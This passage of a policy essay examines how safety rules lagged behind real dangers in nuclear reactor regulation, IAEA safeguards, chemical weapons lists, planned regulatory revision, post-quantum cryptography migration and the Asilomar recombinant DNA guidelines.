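After about two minutes, emergency cooling started automatically. The operators cut it back to a trickle. They had learned to watch the water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling circuit, and never to let the tank fill completely, because a full tank cannot cushion changes in pressure. The level was rising, so they thought the reactor had too much water. The reactor was actually losing water through the valve at the top of the tank, and steam forming in the rest of the circuit was pushing the level up.

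A little over an hour into the accident, the main cooling pumps began to shake because they were pumping a mixture of steam and water. The operators turned them off to prevent damage, which stopped the last strong flow through the core. The water around the top of the core boiled away, and the fuel began to melt. At 6:22 someone closed a second valve behind the stuck one, but restoring steady cooling took hours more, and about half the core melted.

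The containment held. The reactor had contained 66 million curies of radioactive iodine-131, and fewer than 20 curies escaped. WASH-1400 had said that a containment would eventually fail after a meltdown, which was too pessimistic, at least for a meltdown that operators managed to stop. Its finding about small leaks and human error described the accident well. The stuck valve caused a small leak, and the plant's emergency cooling could handle much larger ones, but the operators deliberately reduced the flow, which a second pump could not fix.

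Eighteen months earlier, on 24 September 1977, much the same thing had happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. A relief valve stuck open, the water level in the pressuriser rose, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. They were luckier, because the reactor was running at only 9% of full power and after about 20 minutes an operator worked out what was wrong and blocked the leak.

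Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, saw what the incident could have led to at full power. In February 1978 he recommended warning operators not to reduce emergency cooling too early. His colleagues were still discussing the new instructions when Three Mile Island melted down. The NRC also had reports of the incident, but according to the agency's own history, nobody had put together or passed on what other plants had learned from similar faults.

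### What the Kemeny Commission found

President Carter appointed a commission led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. In October 1979 it concluded that the main problems were with people and organisations rather than equipment. The operators had made serious mistakes, but their training had not prepared them for this accident, and their instructions were confusing. More than 100 alarms had gone off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to tell which ones were important.

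The commission traced part of this to the list of accidents. Regulators and manufacturers had concentrated on large pipe breaks, assuming that a plant that could survive one could also survive anything smaller. But a large break happens so fast that automatic systems handle most of the response, while a small leak develops over hours, during which operators can misunderstand it. The commission also criticised a widespread belief that plants were already safe enough, and it doubted that the NRC could do its job as it was then organised.

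The NRC required better training and more use of control-room simulators. It stationed at least two inspectors at each site, studied small leaks, and opened an office to analyse reports from operating plants. These measures helped, but not at every plant right away. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* describes a 1985 accident at Davis-Besse in which the same kind of valve stuck open again and two operators had to run through locked rooms to restart the pumps.

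The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. INPO sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each member, grades what they find, and circulates reports of faults so that warnings like the Dunn memo reach the operators who need them. Its grades affect what companies pay for insurance. A meltdown at one plant could also close all the others, so each company has a reason to care how its competitors run their plants. INPO keeps its evaluations confidential, which encourages managers to be frank but leaves the public to take much of INPO's work on trust.

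On 26 April 1986, operators running a test at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, turned off safety systems and lost control of the reactor, which exploded. The reactor had no containment building like those on American reactors. Mounfield notes that until then the industry had commonly used the phrase "maximum credible accident". International investigators introduced the term "safety culture" for the habits and priorities that lead people to put safety first even when nobody is checking, which they thought had been missing. They first blamed mainly the operators, but in 1992 they put much more weight on the design, because the control rods could briefly increase the reactor's power as they went in, and the operators had not known how dangerous this was. The idea of safety culture still applied, since Soviet officials and designers had known of the flaw and had neither fixed it nor properly warned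 plant operators.

### Fukushima

When the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) got permission to build the Fukushima Daiichi plant in 1966, it planned for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, based on the wave that a 1960 earthquake in Chile had sent to a port near the plant. TEPCO raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002, after Japanese civil engineers published a new method of calculation, and later to 6.1 metres. The ground around the first four reactors was 10 metres above the sea.

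On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the electricity grid. The three reactors that were running shut down, and emergency diesel generators started. About 50 minutes later a tsunami of roughly 14 to 15 metres flooded the site. The water disabled most of the generators and the switchgear that distributed their power, much of which was in basements. Two of the three reactors also lost battery power, so operators could not read their instruments. The third reactor's batteries ran down over the following day and a half. All three cores melted. One air-cooled generator on higher ground survived and kept two other reactors safe.

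The plant had enough spare equipment to meet the single-failure criterion if generators broke down one at a time, but one wave reached nearly all of it. Japan's regulators had also decided in 1990 that designers need not plan for a long loss of all alternating-current power, because they expected workers to be able to repair the lines or the generators. WASH-1400 had identified such a blackout as an important danger in 1975, and the NRC had made a rule about it in 1988.

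TEPCO had its own estimate of how large a tsunami could hit the plant three years before the accident. In 2002 a Japanese government panel had warned that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench off the coast, including the stretch opposite Fukushima. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that such an earthquake could produce a wave of up to 15.7 metres at the plant. The managers who received the figure asked the civil engineers' society to study the question further and built no new defences in the meantime. TEPCO gave the estimate to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

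In their defence, many experts disputed the panel's warning, and the 2008 figure was a trial calculation. Japan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the government was not liable for failing to order protection. The real earthquake was much larger than the predicted one and its tsunami came from a wider range of directions, so a sea wall designed for the estimate might not have stopped it. One of the four judges dissented, arguing that watertight doors and similar measures could have prevented the disaster. The same court upheld the acquittal of two former TEPCO executives in March 2025.

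The dissent is more convincing on what TEPCO could have done. A sea wall has to be in the right place and high enough, but a generator up a hill only has to stay dry. The surviving generator shows how much even one could do. Uncertainty about the wave was a good reason not to spend a fortune on a wall, but it did not excuse leaving the switchgear in the basement.

The 3.1-metre assumption was reasonable given what engineers knew in 1966, but it was false from the start, since a great tsunami had flooded the same region in the year 869. Technology did not strictly outpace the rule, because the science improved but no new technology made the sea more dangerous. By 2008 TEPCO knew that its figure might be less than half of what it needed, yet it left the limit in place for three years and kept asking for more studies. This conduct fits research cited in *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier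 and colleagues, 2025), which describes Japanese nuclear governance before the accident as encouraging "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

### Did the rules become too strict?

All these accidents suggest that regulators should have demanded more, but many critics conclude from the history of nuclear power that regulators demanded so much that they priced a fairly safe technology out of the market. A utility that cannot afford a reactor may burn coal, which pollutes the air every day, even without an accident. *Book Review*, an essay on Wellock's book *Safe Enough?*, opens with a remark by David Okrent, a former AEC adviser, that regulators who do not pursue safety cost-effectively are killing people.

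Rules built on a list of accidents can waste money as well as miss dangers. Once the large pipe break was on the list, engineers had to prepare for it in detail, however unlikely it was. For example, they installed heavy restraints to stop a broken pipe from whipping about. The NRC's general design criteria (*10 CFR 50 App A*) now let engineers leave such effects out if analysis shows that a break is extremely unlikely. E&E News' *NRC historian details ‘safe enough’ reactor debate* describes risk assessment as a way to set priorities and avoid piling one safety system on another. Saul Levine, who ran the WASH-1400 study from day to day, compared its results with the regulations of 1975 and found some of the rules too strict and others inadequate.

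It is less clear that safety rules killed the industry. Critics point out that plants still under construction in 1979 had to redo expensive work when the rules changed. But according to the NRC's history, utilities had placed no new orders since 1978, the year before Three Mile Island, and the commission gave full-power licences to more than 40 reactors in the nine years after August 1980. The response to the accident therefore cannot explain why the orders stopped. Rules had been multiplying before 1978 too and may share the blame, but GE and its rival Westinghouse had already lost hundreds of millions of dollars on their fixed-price plants in the 1960s, when the rules were much lighter.

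President Trump sided with the critics in May 2025, when he signed an executive order on reforming the NRC. According to the order, only two of the reactors the commission has authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation. The order requires the NRC to rewrite its regulations and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The commission must also reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation adds some risk of cancer, and the related rule that plants must keep doses as low as they reasonably can. The proposed rules were due in February 2026 and the final rules in November.

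Deadlines are a fair response to slow reviews, and a rulebook that has grown for sixty years probably contains rules that do little good. A riskier part of the order requires the NRC to reduce its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the legal minimum and focus the committee's reviews on novel or noteworthy issues. The committee warned of the China syndrome in 1966 while reviewing two plants that the industry saw as larger versions of familiar ones. A committee that focuses on what seems new could miss a danger like that.

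### Three dates for the accident list

The regulators relied on three assumptions that failed at different times.

| Assumption | Adopted | Failed | Rule changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The containment will hold even if the core melts | 1962 | 1966 | 1971 |
| A plant that survives a large pipe break will survive a small leak | 1967 | 1974 | 1979–80 |
| Fukushima will not face a tsunami much above its design height | 1966 | 2008 | 2013 |

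Technology overtook only the containment assumption, which larger reactors made false. The AEC's advisers noticed the problem before those reactors were built, and the AEC drafted new design rules within about a year, though it didn't adopt them until 1971. Officials responded much faster than they did to changes in encryption or computers. But the new rules relied on emergency cooling that nobody had properly tested.

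The other two assumptions were wrong from the start, so their second date is the year when good evidence appeared. For small leaks, that evidence was the draft of WASH-1400, or the Davis-Besse incident of 1977 for anyone who distrusted the draft's calculations. For Fukushima, it was TEPCO's own estimate, though using the government panel's warning instead would move the date six years earlier. Japan's new safety standards took effect in July 2013, more than two years after the tsunami.

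## Inspections and lists that covered only known dangers

Reactor regulators left some accidents off their list because they had not thought of them or did not believe they could happen. A list of nuclear sites or banned chemicals can also have gaps because someone is hiding something. A government that wants a secret bomb can find out what inspectors check and do the work somewhere else. Inspections that cover only declared sites or listed substances can find a danger only if it lies among them.

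### Counting declared material

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970 recognises five countries as nuclear-weapon states and forbids its other members from building or acquiring nuclear weapons. Those members must accept checks, called safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which some people want to copy for AI. The terms are in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), a model agreement usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153.

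Under this agreement a country declares its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it. Inspectors then check the accounts much as auditors check the stock in a warehouse. For each part of a plant, they calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock.

The result should be close to zero if nothing is missing, but it is rarely exactly zero because nobody can measure nuclear material perfectly. Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras.

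Safeguards were meant to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" in good time. This is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make one bomb, allowing for waste in manufacture. Bunn's *International Safeguards* gives it as 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The quantity is a proxy, and in a large plant it is smaller than the measurement error. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, its accounts could be wrong by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, even if no one had stolen any.

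The countries that negotiated the agreement wanted to protect their nuclear industries from disruption and their trade secrets from foreign inspectors, so they kept routine inspections to a minimum. Inspectors could visit only "strategic points" that the country had agreed to in advance. They usually had to give at least 24 hours' notice at the most sensitive plants and a week's notice elsewhere. For each reactor, the agreement allowed a sixth of an inspector's working year, or about 50 days. Uranium mines were exempt, and a country could reject any inspector.

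On paper, the IAEA could do more than this. The agreement gave it the right and the duty to apply safeguards to all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, whether or not the country had declared it. If the agency thought it had too little information, it could ask for a "special inspection" at other locations. But the country had to agree, and if it refused, the agency had to take the dispute to its Board of Governors, made up of member governments.

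In practice, inspectors mostly checked the accounts. A paper that the IAEA prepared for its 1989 General Conference described inspections as mainly meant to confirm that a facility's records were correct. NTI, which works to reduce nuclear dangers, describes safeguards today as checking that declarations are both correct and complete. An auditor who counts every box in a warehouse can show that its records are correct, but not that the owner has no other warehouse.

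### What Iraq had hidden

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and inspectors came about twice a year to its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They checked the reactor fuel that France and the Soviet Union had supplied and found none missing. From the early 1980s, Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings not on the inspectors' route.

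After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in the country. In June, a team photographed lorries driving away with large pieces of equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. The equipment came from calutrons, machines that the United States had used to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and soon abandoned as inefficient. In September, inspectors found documents on weapon design and refused to give them back, so Iraqi guards held the inspectors in a car park for four days.

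The IAEA could fairly say that its inspectors had done what the agreement required. All the declared fuel was still there, and the inspections had probably pushed Iraq towards a slower and more expensive route to a bomb. When the war began, Iraq had produced very little enriched uranium, and estimates of how soon it would have had enough for a weapon varied by years.

But in 1995 Iraq admitted that after invading Kuwait in August 1990 it had started a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared fuel and build one bomb within months. Bombing during the Gulf War stopped the work. Inspectors visited twice a year, so they might have discovered the loss too late to prevent a weapon.

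North Korea soon showed that the right to special inspections meant little if a state refused them. In 1992 the IAEA analysed samples from North Korea's declared plant and found good evidence that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The following February the agency requested a special inspection of two other sites where it suspected that North Korea stored waste from the separation. North Korea refused to let the inspectors in and announced that it would leave the treaty.

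### The Additional Protocol

In May 1997 the IAEA's Board approved a model for a second agreement that each country could sign. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021), the aim was to provide assurance about both declared and possible undeclared activities, and to give a more complete picture of a country's nuclear programme.

A country with a Protocol must tell the agency about its nuclear material and also about its uranium mines, relevant research, factories that make enrichment equipment, exports of such equipment, and the use of every building on a nuclear site. This helps inspectors notice inconsistencies, such as a factory that makes parts for a plant the country says it does not have.

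Inspectors can also visit any place on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice if they are already there for another inspection. They can ask to see other locations to resolve a question or an inconsistency, though the country may restrict what they see to protect secrets.

The Protocol also lets inspectors take environmental samples in many more places. Enriching uranium leaves microscopic particles on walls, floors and equipment, and removing them all is hard. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory measures the uranium isotopes in single particles to find out how enriched the uranium is. In 2003, samples from a renovated workshop in Tehran contained highly enriched uranium that Iran had not declared. Iran said the particles had come in on second-hand equipment from abroad, and later evidence largely supported this. Sampling can therefore show that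 a declaration is incomplete, but inspectors still have to find out why.

### Consent

The NPT requires members without nuclear weapons to accept the basic safeguards, but not the Protocol. Hiroshima for Peace quotes a draft document from an NPT review conference that calls signing a Protocol a "sovereign decision", although a country is legally bound once its Protocol is in force. Brazil opposes making the Protocol the standard for safeguards.

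On 30 June 2025, 191 countries had safeguards agreements in force, and 144 of them also had an Additional Protocol (IAEA, 2025). Of those 144, 138 had the comprehensive agreements that the NPT requires of members without nuclear weapons. The other six, the five nuclear-weapon states and India, had agreements that cover only some of their facilities.

Even in a country with a Protocol, the IAEA may need years to satisfy itself that nothing is hidden. Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report, gives the agency's main findings for 2025 on countries with comprehensive agreements:

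| Countries | Number | What the IAEA concluded |
|---|---|---|
| With a Protocol, evaluation finished | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful use |
| With a Protocol, evaluation still under way | 63 | Declared material remained in peaceful use |
| Without a Protocol | 32 | Declared material remained in peaceful use |

The agency could therefore say no more about 95 of these countries than it could about Iraq in 1990. It gave the fuller assurance for 75 of the 182 countries with comprehensive agreements, or about 41%.

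The IAEA reached no conclusion about 11 countries that had said they had little or no nuclear material. Their agreements used an old text that suspended most inspections based on that statement. The IAEA says its Board decided in 2005 that this was a weakness and approved a stricter text, but each country has to agree to the change.

A country can also withdraw its cooperation. Iran signed a Protocol in 2003 but never brought it into force. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) records that Iran applied the terms provisionally from January 2016 and stopped on 23 February 2021. By September 2026 even basic safeguards had largely broken down. Dünya's *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı* (2026) reports a speech in which the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said it had been forced to withdraw its inspectors from Iran and had checked nothing on the ground there for more than six months, apart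 from one inspection of a power station in June. For over a year it had been unable to track Iran's uranium enriched to 60%.

Governments still negotiate over faster access to declared sites as if it could replace access to undeclared ones. Saudi Arabia had not signed an Additional Protocol by the end of 2024. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* reports that Saudi Arabia's proposed nuclear deal with the United States would allow inspections at as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites. Short notice makes it harder to remove evidence before a visit, but it would not have helped inspectors find Iraq's calutrons.

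The countries most likely to cheat also have the most reason to stay out of the Protocol, so its record among countries that joined may make it look more effective than it is. But a refusal to sign gives other governments a reason to look more closely, and suppliers can decline to sell nuclear technology to a country that won't sign.

### A list with a general ban behind it

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, combines lists with a general ban. Its three lists, called schedules, sort named chemicals by how dangerous they are and how much peaceful use they have. Companies that make or use more than set amounts of these chemicals must report it, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit some of their plants. A factory manager or customs officer can check whether a chemical is listed without guessing what anyone means to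 do with it.

The ban covers chemicals whether or not they are on the schedules. Under the general-purpose criterion, any toxic chemical, or ingredient for making one, counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and holds a type and amount that fit that purpose. Chlorine, which towns use to purify water, is not on any schedule, but dropping it on people is still a chemical attack. In 2023, OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had dropped chlorine on Douma in 2018, killing 43 people.

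In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter with a nerve agent that was not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Soviet scientists had secretly developed this family of nerve agents, and a Russian chemist revealed this in 1992, before any government signed the Convention. Using the agent as a weapon was already banned, because the Convention's general-purpose criterion covers any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, whether or not it is listed.

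In November 2019 the Convention's members agreed to amend the schedules for the first time. They accepted one proposal from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and another from Russia, and the additions took effect in June 2020.

The general ban passed this test, but the list omitted a known family of nerve agents for more than 20 years, and members corrected it only after an attack. Until then, the routine reporting and inspection of listed chemicals did not cover these agents. Governments had some reason to hesitate, because would-be attackers can also use a public list of the worst poisons to decide where to look. Even so, the omission made it easier to work on these chemicals unnoticed.

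Companies that make DNA to order face a similar problem. Many screen each order by comparing it with sequences from known pathogens and toxins. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools for designing proteins could defeat such screening, and that updated software had fixed much of the weakness, but not all. Companies can also check who a customer is and why they want the DNA, which may raise suspicion even when the software finds no match.

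A list makes a rule easy to enforce, and a general clause extends the rule to dangers the list omits. But under a general clause alone, officials may have to prove what someone intended, and people who handle chemicals honestly may not know what is allowed, so the Convention's negotiators also wanted schedules of specific chemicals.

A general clause does little to expose cheating unless someone can investigate beyond the list. INFCIRC/153 also had a general clause, covering all nuclear material in peaceful use, but inspectors' routine powers reached only what countries had declared. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory, a stronger power than the IAEA had in Iraq. But no government used it in the Convention's first 25 years, so it remains untested.

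### Three dates for nuclear safeguards

The IAEA published its model agreement in 1972, and its routine inspections were based on the assumption that a country would get any bomb material from what it had declared. Inspectors in Iraq showed in the summer of 1991 that this was false. The IAEA approved the Additional Protocol about six years later, in May 1997. The lag was about 15 years if counted from the early 1980s, when Iraq began its secret work, although the agency did not know about the problem for most of that time.

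Technology only partly outpaced this rule. Calutrons dated from the 1940s, so a secret enrichment plant was already possible in 1972, though few countries without nuclear weapons could have built one then. More could as industrial skills and equipment spread. Better technology also helped inspectors. By the late 1990s they relied on particle analysis, which they could not have done in 1972.

The date the Protocol takes effect differs from country to country because each has to consent. Australia's took effect in December 1997, the United States' in January 2009, and Iraq's in October 2012. At the end of 2025, 44 countries with comprehensive safeguards agreements still had no Protocol in force.

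## Rules designed to be revised

The IAEA widened its inspections after investigators uncovered Iraq's secret enrichment work, and American regulators took small leaks seriously only after Three Mile Island. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) call this pattern "reality bites back": a rule fails in public, or its opponents discredit it, and events force officials to change it. They searched American regulation for planned revision, which they call planned adaptation. A rule qualifies if its makers commit in advance to re-evaluating it from scratch and somebody systematically gathers new facts to inform the re-evaluation.

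Many programmes either evaluate their rules or revise them, but don't do both. The highway safety agency published studies of how well its old rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case where the agency had used one to change a rule. Other agencies changed or scrapped rules without first finding out what those rules had achieved.

McCray and his co-authors narrowed 32 federal initiatives to five. They dropped over half because they could not confirm that anyone had carried them out, or because the changes were minor. Six of the dropped initiatives were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Every president from Carter to Clinton told agencies to re-examine their old rules, but only the first President Bush's attempt left a public account of what happened. A review clause is therefore weak evidence that a review will take place.

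### Air pollution and air crashes

The most developed of the five programmes sets limits on air pollution. Since 1977 the law has required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its main air-quality standards every five years. Agency scientists summarise the research on a pollutant, and a committee of outside specialists checks the summary before policy officials consider whether to recommend a new limit. The agency has often been late, and it began several reviews only because opponents sued and a court ordered it to. Still, it has reviewed the standards for all six pollutants, tightening some and relaxing others.

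The reviews also changed what the agency measured. Its early soot rules covered all airborne particles. When studies linked illness more closely to small particles, the agency limited those under 10 micrometres across, and later those under 2.5. Congress had paid for a ten-year research programme timed to inform the coming reviews. The officials who kept raising the MTOPS limit on exported computers had no comparable programme to help them check whether they were still measuring the right thing.

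Aviation rules have no fixed review date, but the National Transportation Safety Board keeps teams ready to investigate every civil air accident. It also studies near misses and looks for patterns across many small events, so it can find some problems before they cause an accident. Nobody was doing this kind of analysis for nuclear reactors when a valve stuck open at Davis-Besse in 1977.

The board was once part of the Department of Transportation, as was the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. In 1974, after cargo doors on DC-10 airliners had failed in flight, critics accused the manufacturer, the FAA and the White House of resisting the board's recommendations. Congress made the board independent the next year. FAA staff may help with an investigation but may not help decide the probable cause. The board cannot change a rule itself, but according to a congressional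 report cited by McCray and colleagues, the responsible authorities had adopted over 80% of its more than 10,000 recommendations.

Agencies have good reasons to dislike planned revision. It is hard to punish a company for breaking a rule that may soon disappear, and a small budget for writing new rules does not cover re-examining old ones. Companies often prefer a poor rule that stays the same to a better one that disrupts their plans. In the air-pollution, aviation and drug-safety programmes, the pressure for planned revision came from outside the agency that had to carry it out.

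### Replaceable ciphers

Cryptographers plan for revision more thoroughly than most regulators do. The IETF's *Guidelines for Cryptographic Algorithm Agility and Selecting Mandatory-to-Implement Algorithms* (Housley, 2015) recommends that designers assume every algorithm will eventually become obsolete. It also explains how to make a protocol's ciphers easy to replace, a property called cryptographic agility.

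Each algorithm gets an identifier in a public registry. When two computers connect, they compare the algorithms they support and choose the best one they share. The protocol's main document refers to a separate, shorter document that lists the algorithms every product must support, so the IETF can change the list without revising the whole protocol.

That list can also show developers what changes to expect. In IETF documents, "MUST" marks a requirement and "SHOULD" a strong recommendation. An algorithm marked "SHOULD+" will probably become compulsory, while one marked "MUST-" is compulsory today but is expected to lose that status. A company designing a product to be used for ten years can plan for these changes.

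Removing the old algorithm is harder because server operators fear cutting off customers with old software. Housley gives the example of SHA-1, a method of computing short fingerprints of files. Its replacement took more than five years to be widely used, although engineers specified and programmed it fairly promptly. A retirement date helps because an operator who switches off the old method on that date is no longer acting alone.

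Someone also has to have a replacement ready. In 1997, a year before the Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine broke DES, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers worldwide to propose a successor with keys of at least 128 bits. Fifteen designs qualified. Their creators and other researchers then tried to break them and published what they found. NIST narrowed the field to five in 1999 and in October 2000 chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. It became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in November 2001.

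IBM and the NSA had settled the design of DES largely in private, so outsiders wondered for years whether the agency had weakened it. The AES contest gave rival experts a reason to look for flaws before anyone depended on the winner. Someone could still find a flaw later, but the contest also left several well-studied alternatives.

### Retiring encryption before anyone breaks it

NIST has since run a similar contest to prepare for quantum computers, which use quantum physics to solve certain problems much faster than ordinary computers can. A large enough quantum computer, which nobody is known to have built, could break the public-key methods that protect most internet traffic. According to Infobae's *Qué es la criptografía poscuántica* (2026), NIST started with 82 proposals from 25 countries and took eight years to reach its first three standards, in August 2024. ML-KEM lets two computers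 agree on a key, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA produce digital signatures.

In October 2026 NIST published its final timetable for retiring the old public-key methods. According to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026), the old methods will be "deprecated" after 2030, which means that people may still use them if they assess and accept the risk. NIST's standards will prohibit them after 2035. A presidential order of June 2026 set earlier deadlines for the federal government's most sensitive systems, which must adopt quantum-resistant methods for agreeing on keys by the end of 2030 and for signatures by the end of 2031.

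Keys come first because an eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once a suitable quantum computer exists. Suppose a hospital uses the old methods in 2030 to send a record that must stay secret for 25 years. It will stay secret only if nobody who kept a copy can use such a computer before 2055. Signatures are less urgent because a forger needs the quantum computer while people still trust the signature.

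The 40-bit limit on exported encryption stayed in force for about five years after a researcher broke encryption of that strength. For RSA, the authorities have set an end date of 2035 before anyone can carry out the attack, but the change may still come too slowly. NIST notes that earlier such changes took 10 to 20 years, and 2035 is only 11 years after the new standards appeared. The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* (2026) cites a GAO report of October 2026 which found that federal agencies had not prepared adequately and, for example, had not identified all their vulnerable systems. In FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans*, a former chief information officer of the Energy Department said that even 2031 was "way too late".

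The new standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA both rely on problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November, a month after NIST published the timetable, the AI company Anthropic published four papers that describe a theoretical quantum attack on some of these problems. The papers are based on work by an unreleased version of its Claude model. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that a review group of 21 independent cryptographers found the attack would need far more computing than the best known attacks at the sizes the standards use. Those known attacks are already impractical. Anthropic nevertheless said the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices", according to Anews' *Anthropics AI finds weak spot in future encryption* (2026).

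The timetable stayed in place, and the reviewers advised everyone to keep moving to the new standards because a much smaller quantum computer would break the old methods. They also recommended combining methods that rest on different mathematics, so that one discovery could not defeat both (Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* details their advice). NIST already had some alternatives. SLH-DSA does not use lattices, and in March 2025 the agency had chosen a backup for ML-KEM called HQC, which uses a third kind of mathematics. But a backup that few products support would not help much in an emergency, so this episode was a fairly mild test.

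Hardware limits how agile a system can be. Many devices store the code that checks their software updates in read-only chips. The NSA warned in December 2026 that replacing the cryptography in such equipment may mean replacing the equipment, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. The agency told buyers to look for spare memory and processing power, but they have to buy this capacity years before they know whether they will need it.

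### Should computers negotiate at all?

Negotiation makes downgrade attacks such as Logjam possible. Housley says protocols should protect the negotiation against tampering, but the method of protection will also age. Extra choices also require extra code, and programmers are less likely to notice bugs in code that hardly anyone runs.

Some designers therefore prefer to allow exactly one set of algorithms in each version of a protocol, which leaves nothing for computers to negotiate or administrators to configure. If someone breaks an algorithm, the designers publish a new version and everybody moves to it.

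Moving everybody to a new encryption method can be very difficult. The first Wi-Fi standard offered a single method, WEP, and its designers built many other details of the standard around it. WEP turned out to be weak, and replacing it took an enormous effort, partly because those details had to change too.

Web encryption now combines the two approaches. TLS 1.3, which the IETF published in 2018, dropped many old methods and kept a short list of strong ones. The server's signature now covers the whole negotiation, which closes the gap that Logjam exploited. The IETF has specified its hybrid methods, which pair a quantum-resistant algorithm with a conventional one, only for TLS 1.3, so operators of older servers must upgrade to get them. The NSA tells operators to upgrade and then turn off the old settings, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*.

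Adding a new version doesn't solve the problem by itself, because a server that supports two versions must still agree with each visitor on which to use. It is probably safest to have a short list of options, a protected negotiation and a firm date for switching off the old version. The date matters most because the designers of the 1990s left it out.

Large companies can make such changes for millions of people at once. Cloudflare carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, and Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances* quotes the company's figure that 73% of the human traffic reaching its network had quantum-resistant protection by December 2026. The remaining systems, such as factory controllers and old government databases, will take much longer to change.

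### Starting strict

Unlike cryptographers, who know roughly what an attack will look like, biologists in the early 1970s did not know whether their new technique was dangerous at all. They had learned to cut a piece of DNA from one organism and join it to the DNA of another, usually the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University, who had put off such an experiment himself, asked scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying work.

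About 150 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead under precautions that matched the estimated risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of American biomedical research, turned this agreement into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

The guidelines combined two safeguards. Physical containment ranged from P1, an ordinary tidy laboratory, to P4, a sealed one of the kind used for the deadliest germs. Biological containment meant using bacteria weakened so that they would die outside the laboratory. A researcher could use less of one safeguard by using more of the other. To put random pieces of monkey DNA into bacteria, for instance, a laboratory needed either P4 containment or P3 containment with the most thoroughly tested weakened strain. The NIH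 banned a few experiments outright, including those that transferred genes for powerful toxins.

Scientists then tested the fears. Specialists in gut infections met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 and concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not be made to cause an epidemic. NIH researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice, which very rarely became infected. The NIH relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978 and several more times after that, until most experiments were exempt.

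The historian Susan Wright has questioned how far the evidence justified loosening the rules. The Falmouth meeting mainly discussed epidemics caused by one feeble strain, so it provided little evidence about the risk to laboratory workers or about other organisms. Scientists also wanted to prevent a law Congress was considering, and they worried about competitors abroad. These criticisms are fair as history, but biologists have worked under the looser rules for more than forty years without any known epidemic from this kind of experiment. The NIH therefore seems to have been right about the ordinary work, whatever its motives.

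One advantage of starting strict was that the people who found the guidelines burdensome could also do the experiments to show that they were unnecessary. McCray and colleagues observe that nobody has much reason to study a question that officials have declared closed. If the NIH had begun with loose rules, the burden of producing evidence would have fallen on worried outsiders with no laboratories. The guidelines also let most research continue under containment, whereas a complete ban would have stopped the experiments that settled the matter. Because the guidelines were conditions on grants and not a statute, the NIH could amend them without going back to Congress, but they did not bind private companies, which followed them voluntarily.

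### Making the operator argue

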